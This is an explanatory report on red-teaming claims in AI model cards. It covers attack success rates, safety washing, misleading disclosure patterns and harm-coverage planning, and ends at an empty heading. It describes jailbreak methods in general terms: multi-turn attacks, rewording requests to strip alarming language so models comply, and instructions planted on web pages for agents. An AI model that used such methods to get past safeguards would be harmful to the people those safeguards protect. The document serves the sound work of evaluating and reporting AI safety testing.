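# Red-Teaming Claims in AI Model Cards: What Counts as Adequate Testing and How to Report Attack Success Rates

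## Model cards, red-teaming and safety washing

A model card is a document that a developer publishes alongside an AI model to explain what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Developers of the largest language models often call theirs a system card. Many cards report red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model before release to see whether they can make it do something harmful. The strength of this evidence depends on what the testers did, and the term "red-teaming" covers two quite different kinds of work.

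### What model cards were for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They worried that people were using machine learning models in settings for which nobody had checked them. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, a problem that a single accuracy figure hides.

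"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a one-to-two-page record of a model's intended uses, the uses it was unfit for, the test data and the reasons for choosing each measure. The main part was a set of results broken down by group, with confidence intervals where possible. The paper included two example cards. The card for a smile detector showed that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other people. The card for a program that scores the toxicity of online comments compared two versions. The early one did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. The paper cited this change as a reason to issue a new card with every release.

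The template has no heading for adversarial testing. Mitchell and colleagues listed such testing and third-party audits among the tools that should accompany cards, because they thought a card depends on the integrity of whoever creates it. They also doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, "whether intended or unintended".

### How cards became the main public evidence

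A general-purpose language model does thousands of things, while a smile detector does only one. The public also uses the language model with filters, usage rules and monitoring in place, which may stop a harm the bare model would produce. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs a car around it to go anywhere. The paper credits Meta with formalizing the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole product and a document about the model alone will miss some of it.

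OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) cites both model cards and system cards as its inspiration. It covers access controls and abuse monitoring as well as the model, and it compares an early version of GPT-4 that had few safety measures with the version OpenAI launched. Anthropic also publishes system cards, while Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products serve much the same purpose. A document's title is therefore not a reliable indication of what it contains.

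Outsiders rely on model cards because they often have little other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists used the GPT-4 card to reconstruct what OpenAI had done before release. The newsletter Transformer, in *The problem with DeepSeek* (2025), noted that the card for v3.2, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, mentioned no safety testing before release. DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them, but readers could not tell. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz starts his reviews of new models from the card, and in *GPT 5.5* (2026) he found OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 so thin that he doubted its tests would detect a new problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that regulators have begun to treat developers' safety evaluations as the main empirical basis for their decisions.

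This is a lot to expect of a document that a company writes about its own product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A large survey cited in *MetaGAI* (2026) found that the evaluation and limitation sections of model cards were often missing or incomplete.

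### Two activities with one name

Red-teaming began as "a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking" (*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026) and only later became a technical routine. One branch, here called exploratory search, still resembles that exercise. Skilled people probe a model, follow hunches, drop approaches that seem unpromising and pursue those that start to work. They produce a list of failures, and each one they can reproduce proves that the model can fail in that way.

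OpenAI ran a search of this kind on GPT-4. From August 2022 it recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields that included chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. They began with guesses about where the risk was highest and adjusted over several rounds while OpenAI added safety measures. In the card, OpenAI calls the exercise very useful but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Unlike a fixed test, exploration can turn up harms nobody had thought to list. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, gives the example of persuasion. Newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive than older chatbots, but existing benchmarks measured only harms that people already recognized, so the team had to work out for itself how someone might use that ability maliciously.

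In measured adversarial testing, testers choose the harms, prompts, method of attack and scoring rule first, then run all the prompts and count the results. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 this way. It wrote prompts designed to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, used classifiers and human reviewers to label the replies, and compared the results across versions of the model during training.

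OpenAI separated the two in its card, under the headings "qualitative" and "quantitative", and used the term red-teaming for the expert probing. In a footnote, it acknowledges that the term causes confusion and promises clearer language, partly to avoid "false assurances". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, still use "red teaming" for the whole family of methods, and write that people traditionally used the practice for qualitative insight but now increasingly use it to produce numbers.

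This confusion matters most when red-teaming finds no failures. Suppose two model cards each report that result for fraud. For the first, ten experts spent a week trying whatever occurred to them. For the second, a team ran 300 distinct fraud requests through a fixed attack method, and a reliable judge marked none of the replies as harmful. If attacks of that kind succeeded 1% of the time and the tests were independent, 300 tests would produce no failures only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A reader can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate under those conditions is below about 1%.

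The experts' week of testing doesn't support such a figure. Nobody knows how many different attacks they tried, how similar those attacks were, or whether they gave up early. The experts may well have been better at finding flaws, and any flaw they found would have counted for a lot. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is right to warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, since testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

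A measured harm rate of zero is good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur, who works at a security firm's research lab, considers a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set called AdvBench. Such a run cuts the odds that the true harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. A reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, but when the harm is rare, even a long clean run is almost no evidence that it can't.

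Some exercises mix the two activities, and they can be informative if the testers report how much effort they put into the search. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the security research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a search for "universal jailbreaks", meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where it estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200. The zero counts are informative because FAR.AI reported its search effort and the Grok result shows that its method can find such attacks. But these counts are not success rates, since an attack that worked on half the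 requests in a domain would not be counted.

### Attack success rate

Measured testing usually produces an attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attacks that a judge counted as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues break the process into parts, which a single attack can illustrate.

The tester begins with a goal, such as a message that impersonates a bank to get a customer's password. A plain request for that message is the base prompt. The tester sends the model the base prompt if the test concerns direct requests, or a version altered by the attack method under study. The result also depends on the developer's standing instructions to the model, how random its replies are, and whether the product's filters are on. A judge, which may be a person, a simple text-matching program or another language model, then applies a rule for what counts as success to the model's response and records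 1 or 0.

Repeat this for *n* goals, with one attempt at each, and the calculation is an average of the verdicts:

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

If the judge records 14 successes in 200 goals, the attack success rate (ASR) is 7%. If the testers had tried each goal fifty times and counted it as a success when any attempt worked, they would probably have reported a higher ASR for the same model, so the number of attempts should appear next to the rate.

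A judge's verdict is only a proxy for whether a response is the kind of behaviour being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from an "oracle", an ideal ruling on that question. Suppose the model explains how bank impersonation works but never writes the message. One judge will score that as a success and another as a failure, so the ASR can change with the judge even when the model stays the same. Kaur makes the wider point that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way the testers drew their sample.

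Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with medicine. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, that is a fact about those patients. Claiming that the treatment is better than the old one also requires an argument that the trial patients resemble other patients and that three-year survival is the right thing to compare. Similarly, an ASR of 7% describes the results for 200 goals on a particular day. "The model resists 93% of fraud attempts" is a claim about all the attempts that real fraudsters will make, which those results may or may not support.

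### Two meanings of safety washing

Safety washing is presenting an AI system as safer, or better tested, than the evidence shows. It is analogous to greenwashing, the practice of presenting a product as less harmful to the environment than it is. A model card can mislead by overstating the work done, such as describing a few days of probing as thorough testing, or by reporting only the favorable results.

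*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for passing off an improvement in general capability as an advance in safety. A larger model scores better on nearly every test, including many described as safety tests, so its developer can announce safety progress without having done any safety work.

To find out which tests are prone to this, Ren and colleagues gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They identified the single dimension that explained the most variation in these scores, about 71%, and used each model's position on it as a capabilities score. Then they ranked the same models on a range of safety benchmarks, with scores arranged so that higher meant safer, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100% means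 the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed.

| Benchmark | Intended measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of models on long, difficult texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Fit with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Even treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
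| GCG jailbreaks | Resistance to computer-optimized attacks | −28.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attacks collected from real use | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Willingness to disagree with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Absence of hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks were largely measuring capability. Ren and colleagues also described what they saw as a case of a developer presenting capability as safety. Google DeepMind had reported as a safety result one part of a bias benchmark that correlated with capability at 76.8%, although the benchmark's designers had included that part only for contrast.

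Ren and colleagues more or less accept that a model which repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But they argue that if scale alone will fix a problem, safety researchers should work on something else, and developers should not advertise the fix as a safety achievement, especially when the same growth in capability gives the model more knowledge that someone could misuse.

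Jailbreak tests did fairly well in the study because the more capable models in the sample resisted attack no better, and perhaps slightly worse, than the less capable ones. A developer therefore could not have improved its ASR simply by training a bigger model. The finding covers only models from 2024 and earlier, some of them very small, and attacks that other researchers had prepared in advance. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability does not make a test a good one.

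A jailbreak result to which their criticism doesn't apply can still mislead if the card overstates how much testing was done. The broader meaning is therefore more useful for claims about red-teaming, and from here on safety washing means presenting a system as safer or better tested than the evidence shows. This definition doesn't require intent, because outsiders can compare a claim with its evidence but can seldom tell what the writer of a card had in mind. For example, a team has safety-washed its model if its experts looked for a week, found nothing and sincerely wrote that the model "is robust to fraud".

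## How thin testing comes to be described as extensive

A developer can mislead readers about its red-teaming without stating anything false. It can report the effort but not the result, or give a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. The table lists seven common patterns, each with an invented example.

| Pattern | What a card might print | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Effort without results | "Experts spent thousands of hours attacking the model." | What did they find, and in which areas? |
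| Results without a denominator | "We saw harmful replies in only four cases." | Four out of how many, with how many tries at each? |
| One pooled rate | "The model refused 99% of harmful requests." | What was the rate in the worst category? |
| Old public test sets | "The model scored 98% on a standard safety benchmark." | Could it have trained on the test, and does the score survive rewording? |
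| Partners without findings | "We worked with leading outside organizations on safety testing." | What did each one conclude, and was it free to publish? |
| A different version | "We red-teamed the model throughout development." | Did anyone test the released version, with the same filters? |
| Improvement without uncertainty | "Harmful replies fell by half compared with our last model." | From how many failures to how many? |

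### Effort and partners in place of findings

"Thousands of hours" sounds reassuring partly because few readers know what red-teaming is supposed to produce. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, how to do it or what to publish afterwards. Most of the exercises had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behavior. In two cases red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release, while in others crowdworkers or members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

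Developers published examples of harmful behavior from only three of the six exercises. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of those three. Developers often gave few specifics about their fixes, so Feffer and colleagues had trouble telling whether anyone had dealt with the problems. All six exercises turned up problematic behavior, and none led to a decision against release. Fixing a flaw is often the right response to finding it, so this doesn't prove the exercises were for show. But a reader who knows only that experts spent months testing a model can't tell whether it resisted their attacks or failed constantly until the developer patched it.

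Testing hours are also a poor guide to coverage. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there, which can leave harder areas untested. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the risk area named in testers' instructions affected what they drew out of a model about as much as switching models. If nobody asked the testers to look for fraud, a lack of fraud findings is weak evidence of safety in that area, however long they worked.

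Feffer and colleagues found their six cases by searching news stories and public reports. All six date from 2023 or earlier, but the pattern has continued. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the documents of seven developers. It found that Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests and red-teaming for chemical and biological weapons but gave no details or numbers. VentureBeat compared what three developers disclose about their defenses against attacks hidden in the material a model reads. One developer's entry for outside red-teaming read only "400+ external testers".

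Naming respected partners can make thin testing sound extensive, just as citing a count of hours can. A second document from the institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), describes outside testing at Google DeepMind. Outside groups chose their own methods, but Google's staff then rated how severe the outputs were and wrote the reports. For xAI, the document's evidence of outside testing was the company's own answer to a survey.

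Outside testers may also have agreed to keep their findings confidential. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, graded Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw. AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and published no safety score. A model card that mentioned the audit would therefore give readers no result, even though the audit may have been excellent and solved the hard problem of letting each side keep its secrets from the other. Independent researchers who find jailbreaks have even less say. According to Barton-Cooper, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they face non-disclosure agreements and developers who grade the severity of findings by their own private rules.

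### Percentages with parts missing

Kaur searched nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for harm rates that a reader could check. Only one result had an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents included the information needed to judge how far the tests overlapped.

Kaur doesn't identify the complete result, but discusses one that fits elsewhere in the paper, from Anthropic's card for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%, 95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%), the model gave a reply that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Even this result omits the rate per reply, which would be more useful to users because replies are what they receive. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts that led to such a reply, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply from the card.

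The review is weak evidence about today's cards. Kaur calls it preliminary and leaves the full audit to separate work. Eight of the nine documents date from 2023 or 2024, and the ninth is from May 2025.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a newer count covering ten models, found an at least partly reported one-shot ASR for seven but an ASR within 100 attempts for only two. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a ranking, because the models are not a random sample and 13 of the 70 values in its main comparison are estimates. The gap in reporting still matters because a model that resists a single request may comply after repeated attempts. VentureBeat cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the security firm Promptfoo, in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attacks ran over several turns. OpenAI's card for the model had no equivalent figure.

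Pooling results across types of harm can hide a serious weakness even when every number is correct. Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 harmful requests. Of these, 960 ask for insults and profanity, and 2 succeed. The other 40 concern biological weapons, and 8 succeed. The pooled ASR is 10 in 1,000, so the developer can truthfully write that the model refused 99% of harmful requests, although one in five requests about biological weapons succeeded. The developer can also lower the pooled rate by adding more prompts that the model reliably refuses.

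Some summaries avoid this problem. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) notes that OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium because its highest score in any category, for persuasion, was medium. This kind of rating still leaves out a lot, but it prevents a bad result in one category from being averaged away.

A pooled rate also doesn't show which harms nobody tested for. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators for anything on child sexual abuse material. Among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to it. Several popular products, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card. The paper adds that systems without this documentation may still have safeguards.

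Raw counts matter most when a developer claims improvement. Suppose an old model failed on 10 of 500 prompts and its successor failed on 5. The developer could accurately report that harmful replies fell by half, but if the models were equally safe and each of the 15 failures was equally likely to come from either one, a split at least this uneven would happen about 30% of the time. In Kaur's simulations, with a test the size of AdvBench, a real halving of a 1% harm rate would reach statistical significance less than a quarter of the time. A reader who has the counts can do this check in a minute. One developer's entry in VentureBeat's comparison reads "relative improvements only", which doesn't give readers the counts they need for it.

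### Results from the wrong test or the wrong model

AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely cited sets of harmful requests, date from 2023 and 2024 and are publicly available. A developer may have trained its model on them, either deliberately or because copies turned up in text gathered from the web. A good score may then show only that the model recognizes the questions.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) tested how much these scores depend on wording by removing the language that makes the requests sound harmful while keeping their purpose. On AdvBench, the average ASR was 5.38% with the original wording and 86.79% after the rewriting. For HarmBench, the two averages were 13.79% and 79.83%. These results make it hard to treat a 5% ASR on the original AdvBench as evidence about people who phrase their requests differently. Some of the rewriting also changed the setting of a request, so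 the figures don't isolate the effect of wording. They also don't prove that the models had trained on the tests, since a model could learn to react to alarming words without seeing these prompts.

Developers can help by stating in the card how they checked for test material in the training data. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula found more on this in Anthropic's card for the two 2026 models than in the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed. It also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal tools, very large amounts of computing power or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. Simula adds that this is common across the industry.

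Even a good test may be of a version that is never released. In its card for o1, OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested a near-final version and that the finished model might perform differently, for instance because its parameters or system prompt had changed. Samadi counts such caveats as a strength, which seems right, because without them readers would assume that the results describe the released model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which developers state whether their results come from a different version and whether they tested earlier versions without reporting the results. The second disclosure matters because a developer could otherwise publish only its best run.

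The mismatch is larger for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by browsing websites or running code. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the agents in a recent index had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the model inside an agent was probably written with conversations in mind, and a refusal rate for conversations is a poor predictor of what the agent will do with a browser.

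Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate and sensible. OpenAI (2026), in a post about outside cybersecurity tests, explains that some evaluators get a model with lowered safeguards so they can measure its underlying ability. This can be a more demanding test than one of the public product, but it doesn't show that the product's filters work. The card therefore has to state which configuration produced each number.

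### What surveys of cards can measure

Counting which topics appear in model cards is much easier than judging the testing behind them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and marked each of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. A caption in the paper puts coverage of safety-critical topics "often" below 50%, but the text gives higher figures for safety evaluation (about 65% of cards) and bias (about 60%), though that coverage was often superficial. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, appeared in about 20%.

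Mamirov and colleagues also used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models against a longer checklist. Developers including Anthropic, xAI and Meta reached about 80%. Red-teaming results count for only 1 point in 100, with another 4 for jailbreaks, so a developer could publish nothing about its red team and lose few marks. A detailed description of a bad test would earn full marks. The low weight given to red-teaming may be part of why Meta scored well, although the Future of Life Institute found no details in the Llama 4 card's account of chemical and biological red-teaming. The two exercises also covered different material, since Mamirov and colleagues searched blog posts and technical reports as well as cards.

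*Safety Washing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the term for the way current evaluations systematically overestimate a model's safety. It describes five mechanisms by which this happens and argues that published results already contain evidence of each. From these it builds the Safety Washing Index, a rubric with several criteria for auditors. A benchmark score can mislead because users' requests differ from those in the test, and the paper usefully separates this problem from a "structural" break between the score and real behavior. A rubric for the quality of tests is a better idea than a count of topics, but an auditor who has only the model card may lack the facts needed to fill in the rubric.

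Close reading comes closer to assessing quality, but it relies on one reader's judgment. Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the stronger ones, an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result through the safeguards to the decision to release. The weaker ones gave polished conclusions without the decision rule, the test conditions or the exact model version. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a related complaint about tests for dangerous abilities. Models often seem to do well on these tests, which is a worrying sign, and companies usually don't explain why they still consider the results safe.

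### Why developers leave things out

Developers have real reasons for saying less than outsiders want, but each reason covers only some of the seven patterns.

Time pressure is one reason thin testing comes to be described as extensive. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation takes dedicated staff and companies in a hurry to release a model tend to give it lower priority. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "Preview" with a 17-page card and promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Deadlines also lead teams to test unfinished versions, because red-teaming takes weeks and a model may keep changing until shortly before launch. Even on a tight schedule, though, a developer has time to add a line naming the version tested.

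Security is a good reason to withhold successful attacks, and Feffer and colleagues found that developers had withheld national security findings for this reason. It is a much weaker reason to omit the number of tests or their cost, and Feffer and colleagues consider cost figures fairly low-risk to publish. They also want reports to name any significant risk the testers knowingly skipped, so people can judge whether the testing is relevant to how they use the model.

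Commercial secrecy explains some of the rest. A developer that won't disclose its training data will struggle to prove that a public test set wasn't in it. Confidentiality can also protect outside testers. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google protects evaluators' intellectual property by not logging or keeping what they type into its models. This helps explain why partners' prompts stay private, but not why a card can't include a paragraph with each partner's conclusions.

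The lack of an agreed standard is probably the best excuse for numbers that don't match from card to card, though a developer can explain its own way of counting without one. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most regulations and frameworks give little guidance on rigorous reporting. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited how three leading developers report on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. It found that Anthropic defines some of the key measures differently, which makes comparison harder. Reporting can fall short even where a standard exists. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a reporting framework for chemical and biological tests, and found areas where developers disclosed little.

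How companies divide up the work may matter as much as any policy. Mamirov and colleagues describe engineers, safety teams and communications staff who operate separately, with information scattered across internal reports. After two rounds of editing, a safety team's "we ran 300 fraud prompts and saw no failures" could become "extensive testing found no fraud risk." Incentives add to the problem because developers gain from presenting their systems favorably, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges.

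The hardest patterns to excuse are reporting a rate without the number of tests and reporting it without its uncertainty. Kaur points out that a laboratory already has the figures it needs when it runs the evaluation. Whoever calculated the percentage in a card had to know the number of tests.

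## Choosing harm categories and test prompts

An attack success rate covers only the harms that somebody decided to test. A coverage plan records that decision before testing starts. It lists the harms, the people who might cause them, and the ways they might use the product, and marks which combinations the testers will try.

### Starting from the usage policy

A good starting point for choosing harm categories is the developer's usage policy, which publicly lists what customers may not do with the model. The developer has already declared these uses unacceptable, so a reader can reasonably ask for a test result on each.

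In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested models against their developers' own policies. They matched Anthropic's policy to 31 risk categories and found that the company's Claude 3 models refused over 90% of risky requests in most of them, but under 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance. Those models are long out of date, but the method still works. Such a gap between policy and behavior means either that the model is too compliant or that the policy forbids something the developer doesn't really mind.

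Policies also change. OpenAI's January 2024 policy no longer listed military uses as a separate prohibition, and Zeng and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of requests in that category. A coverage plan should therefore give the date of the policy it follows.

A usage policy sets rules for users, so it tends to miss harms that occur when nobody breaks a rule, such as wrong medical advice to someone who asked in good faith. Ready-made benchmarks don't fill this gap very well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only risks their designers had defined in advance. Only two could find risks that nobody had anticipated. A team that relies on benchmarks should also set aside time for exploratory search and add a row to its plan whenever it finds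 something new.

The plan also needs a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, what access they have and what they want. Chouldechova and colleagues give a more formal version with three parts: a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of attack goals (what attackers ask for, and how often) and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and information. The test prompts should then be a fair sample of those goals.

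A model card that claims testing for fraud should state which kinds of attacker the testers imitated. A teenager with a free account might ask outright for a fake message from a bank. A criminal group might pay for API access, want thousands of personalized messages a day and reword every request the model refuses. Someone else might plant instructions on a web page for another person's AI agent to read. A model could refuse the teenager every time and still help the criminal group. Some threat models have no attacker. With self-harm, for instance, the person at risk is often the user.

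The team can now split each category into subcategories and rate how severe a successful attack would be. It will probably have to write its own severity scale. Only 36 of the benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with a source such as prior research, an industry standard or a usage policy. A simple scale could be based on how many people a successful attack might hurt, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

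### What three public schemes leave out

Few teams write all their categories from scratch. Three public schemes illustrate the choices.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers. The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, and its confidential official set has 1,000 prompts for each. A written standard for each category defines which replies are acceptable. For example, a model may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The prompts imitate two kinds of user, one who asks directly and one who adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

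For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) summarized the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote 510 harmful behaviors in seven categories using the summary as a guide. Zeng and colleagues drew on policies in more detail for AIR-Bench, extracting 314 specific risks from eight government frameworks and 16 company policies. They grouped the risks into 45 categories and produced 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per risk.

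| Scheme | Categories | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate 1.0 | 12 hazards, from violent crime to privacy | Bias, accuracy of medical advice, expert attackers |
| HarmBench | 7 categories, including cybercrime, copyright and misinformation | No separate category for self-harm, hate speech or child sexual exploitation |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314 risks in 45 categories | Risks that entered laws and policies later; safeguards around the model |

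Zeng and colleagues also checked three other benchmarks against their 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier test sets, covered the most, at 32. None of the three covered non-consensual nudity, discrimination or automated decisions about people, such as loan approvals. The comparison helped make the case for AIR-Bench, and some of the 45 categories come from rules that won't apply to every developer, but few developers could justify leaving discrimination out of their tests.

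A scheme can also appear to cover a harm that it barely tests. AILuminate's nonviolent crimes category includes threats, labor trafficking, fraud, theft, arson, drug offenses, illegal gun-making and hacking. A system gets one grade for all of them, so reliable refusals on arson could hide a weakness on fraud.

AIR-Bench's subcategories show that this happens in practice. The 22 models in the study refused requests for hate speech more consistently than requests in any other category. Nearly all refused to write hate speech about age, but many often complied when asked for hate speech about gender, occupation or genetic information. In the self-injury category, the models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. Eighteen prompts per risk give only a rough result for any one model, but a pattern across many models is stronger evidence.

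Two schemes can also define similarly named categories differently. AILuminate accepts medical or legal advice that carries a disclaimer, without checking whether the advice is correct. AIR-Bench's general scoring rule counts detailed help with a risky request as a failure even with a disclaimer. A detailed medical answer with a disclaimer could therefore pass one test and fail the other. A card that borrows a category should give its definition as well as its name.

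### Languages, conversations, images and tools

The second dimension of a coverage plan is how a request reaches the model. Each test in AILuminate 1.0 consists of one written English message and one reply, which keeps the measurement clean but leaves out much ordinary use.

Translating existing prompts into another language is much faster than writing new ones, but a translated English insult may not be one that anybody uses in Hindi. The main suppliers of AILuminate's Hindi prompts relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. MLCommons recognized this as a weakness and asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organization, to write new prompts. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to produce 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes.

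Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that single-message tests miss hazards that emerge over a long dialogue or build up through repeated use. This is especially important for self-harm, because someone in distress may write nothing alarming until the twentieth message.

Some harmful requests look harmless without the accompanying image. In a pilot study, MLCommons paired the question "Should I drink this?" with a picture of a bottle of bleach. Commercial systems gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of such tests, and open systems to as many as 14%. Some open systems appeared "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request, and they could become unsafe once developers improve their ability to interpret images. HarmBench includes 110 behaviors with images and 100 with background text, such as a profile of the person a message should persuade. None of the three schemes tests audio.

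Tool use is probably the largest gap in testing current products. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks had left weaknesses in tool use and failures over several steps of reasoning largely unexplored. Tools let an agent carry out harmful actions. For example, a chatbot may write a fraudulent email, but an agent with access to an email account can also send it to 500 people. Testers therefore need attack goals that are actions, and a safe copy of the tools to attempt them with.

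### A small coverage grid

Suppose a developer sells an assistant that works in English and Hindi, accepts images, and can browse the web and send email. Its policy forbids fraud, promotion of self-harm and help with biological weapons. The test plan pairs each of five harm subcategories with each of five ways of using the product, which gives 25 cells.

| Subcategory | Severity | English, one message | English, long conversation | Hindi, one message | Image with text | Agent with browser and email |
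|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: bank impersonation | High | Tested | Tested | **Empty** | Tested | **Empty** |
| Fraud: fake investments | High | Tested | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Self-harm: suicide | Extreme | Tested | **Empty** | Tested | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Self-harm: disordered eating | High | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Biological weapons | Extreme | Tested | Tested | **Empty** | Tested | **Empty** |

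The testers filled nine cells and left 16 empty. The developer could still truthfully write that it red-teamed fraud, self-harm and biological weapons, and that its tests included Hindi, long conversations and images. Readers would need the grid to see that nobody tested disordered eating or the agent, and that the Hindi tests covered only suicide.

Filling every cell would take a lot of work, since each needs enough prompts to support its own claim, and adding a second type of attacker would double the grid, so the team has to choose which cells to fill. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often a failure would arise in real use by multiplying the share of requests the model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. Suppose the model refuses 95% of requests in each of two categories. If one category makes up 1 in 100 messages, about 5 messages in 10,000 will be harmful requests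 that the model doesn't refuse. If the other makes up 1 in 100,000, the figure is 5 in 10 million.

Severity matters as well as frequency, because a single success with a biological weapon could do more harm than any number of insults. Long conversations about suicide look like the most urgent gap in this grid because the harm is extreme, the users are easy to imagine, and the test needs no special equipment. Fraud by the email agent would come soon after.

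### Whether complying would be harmful

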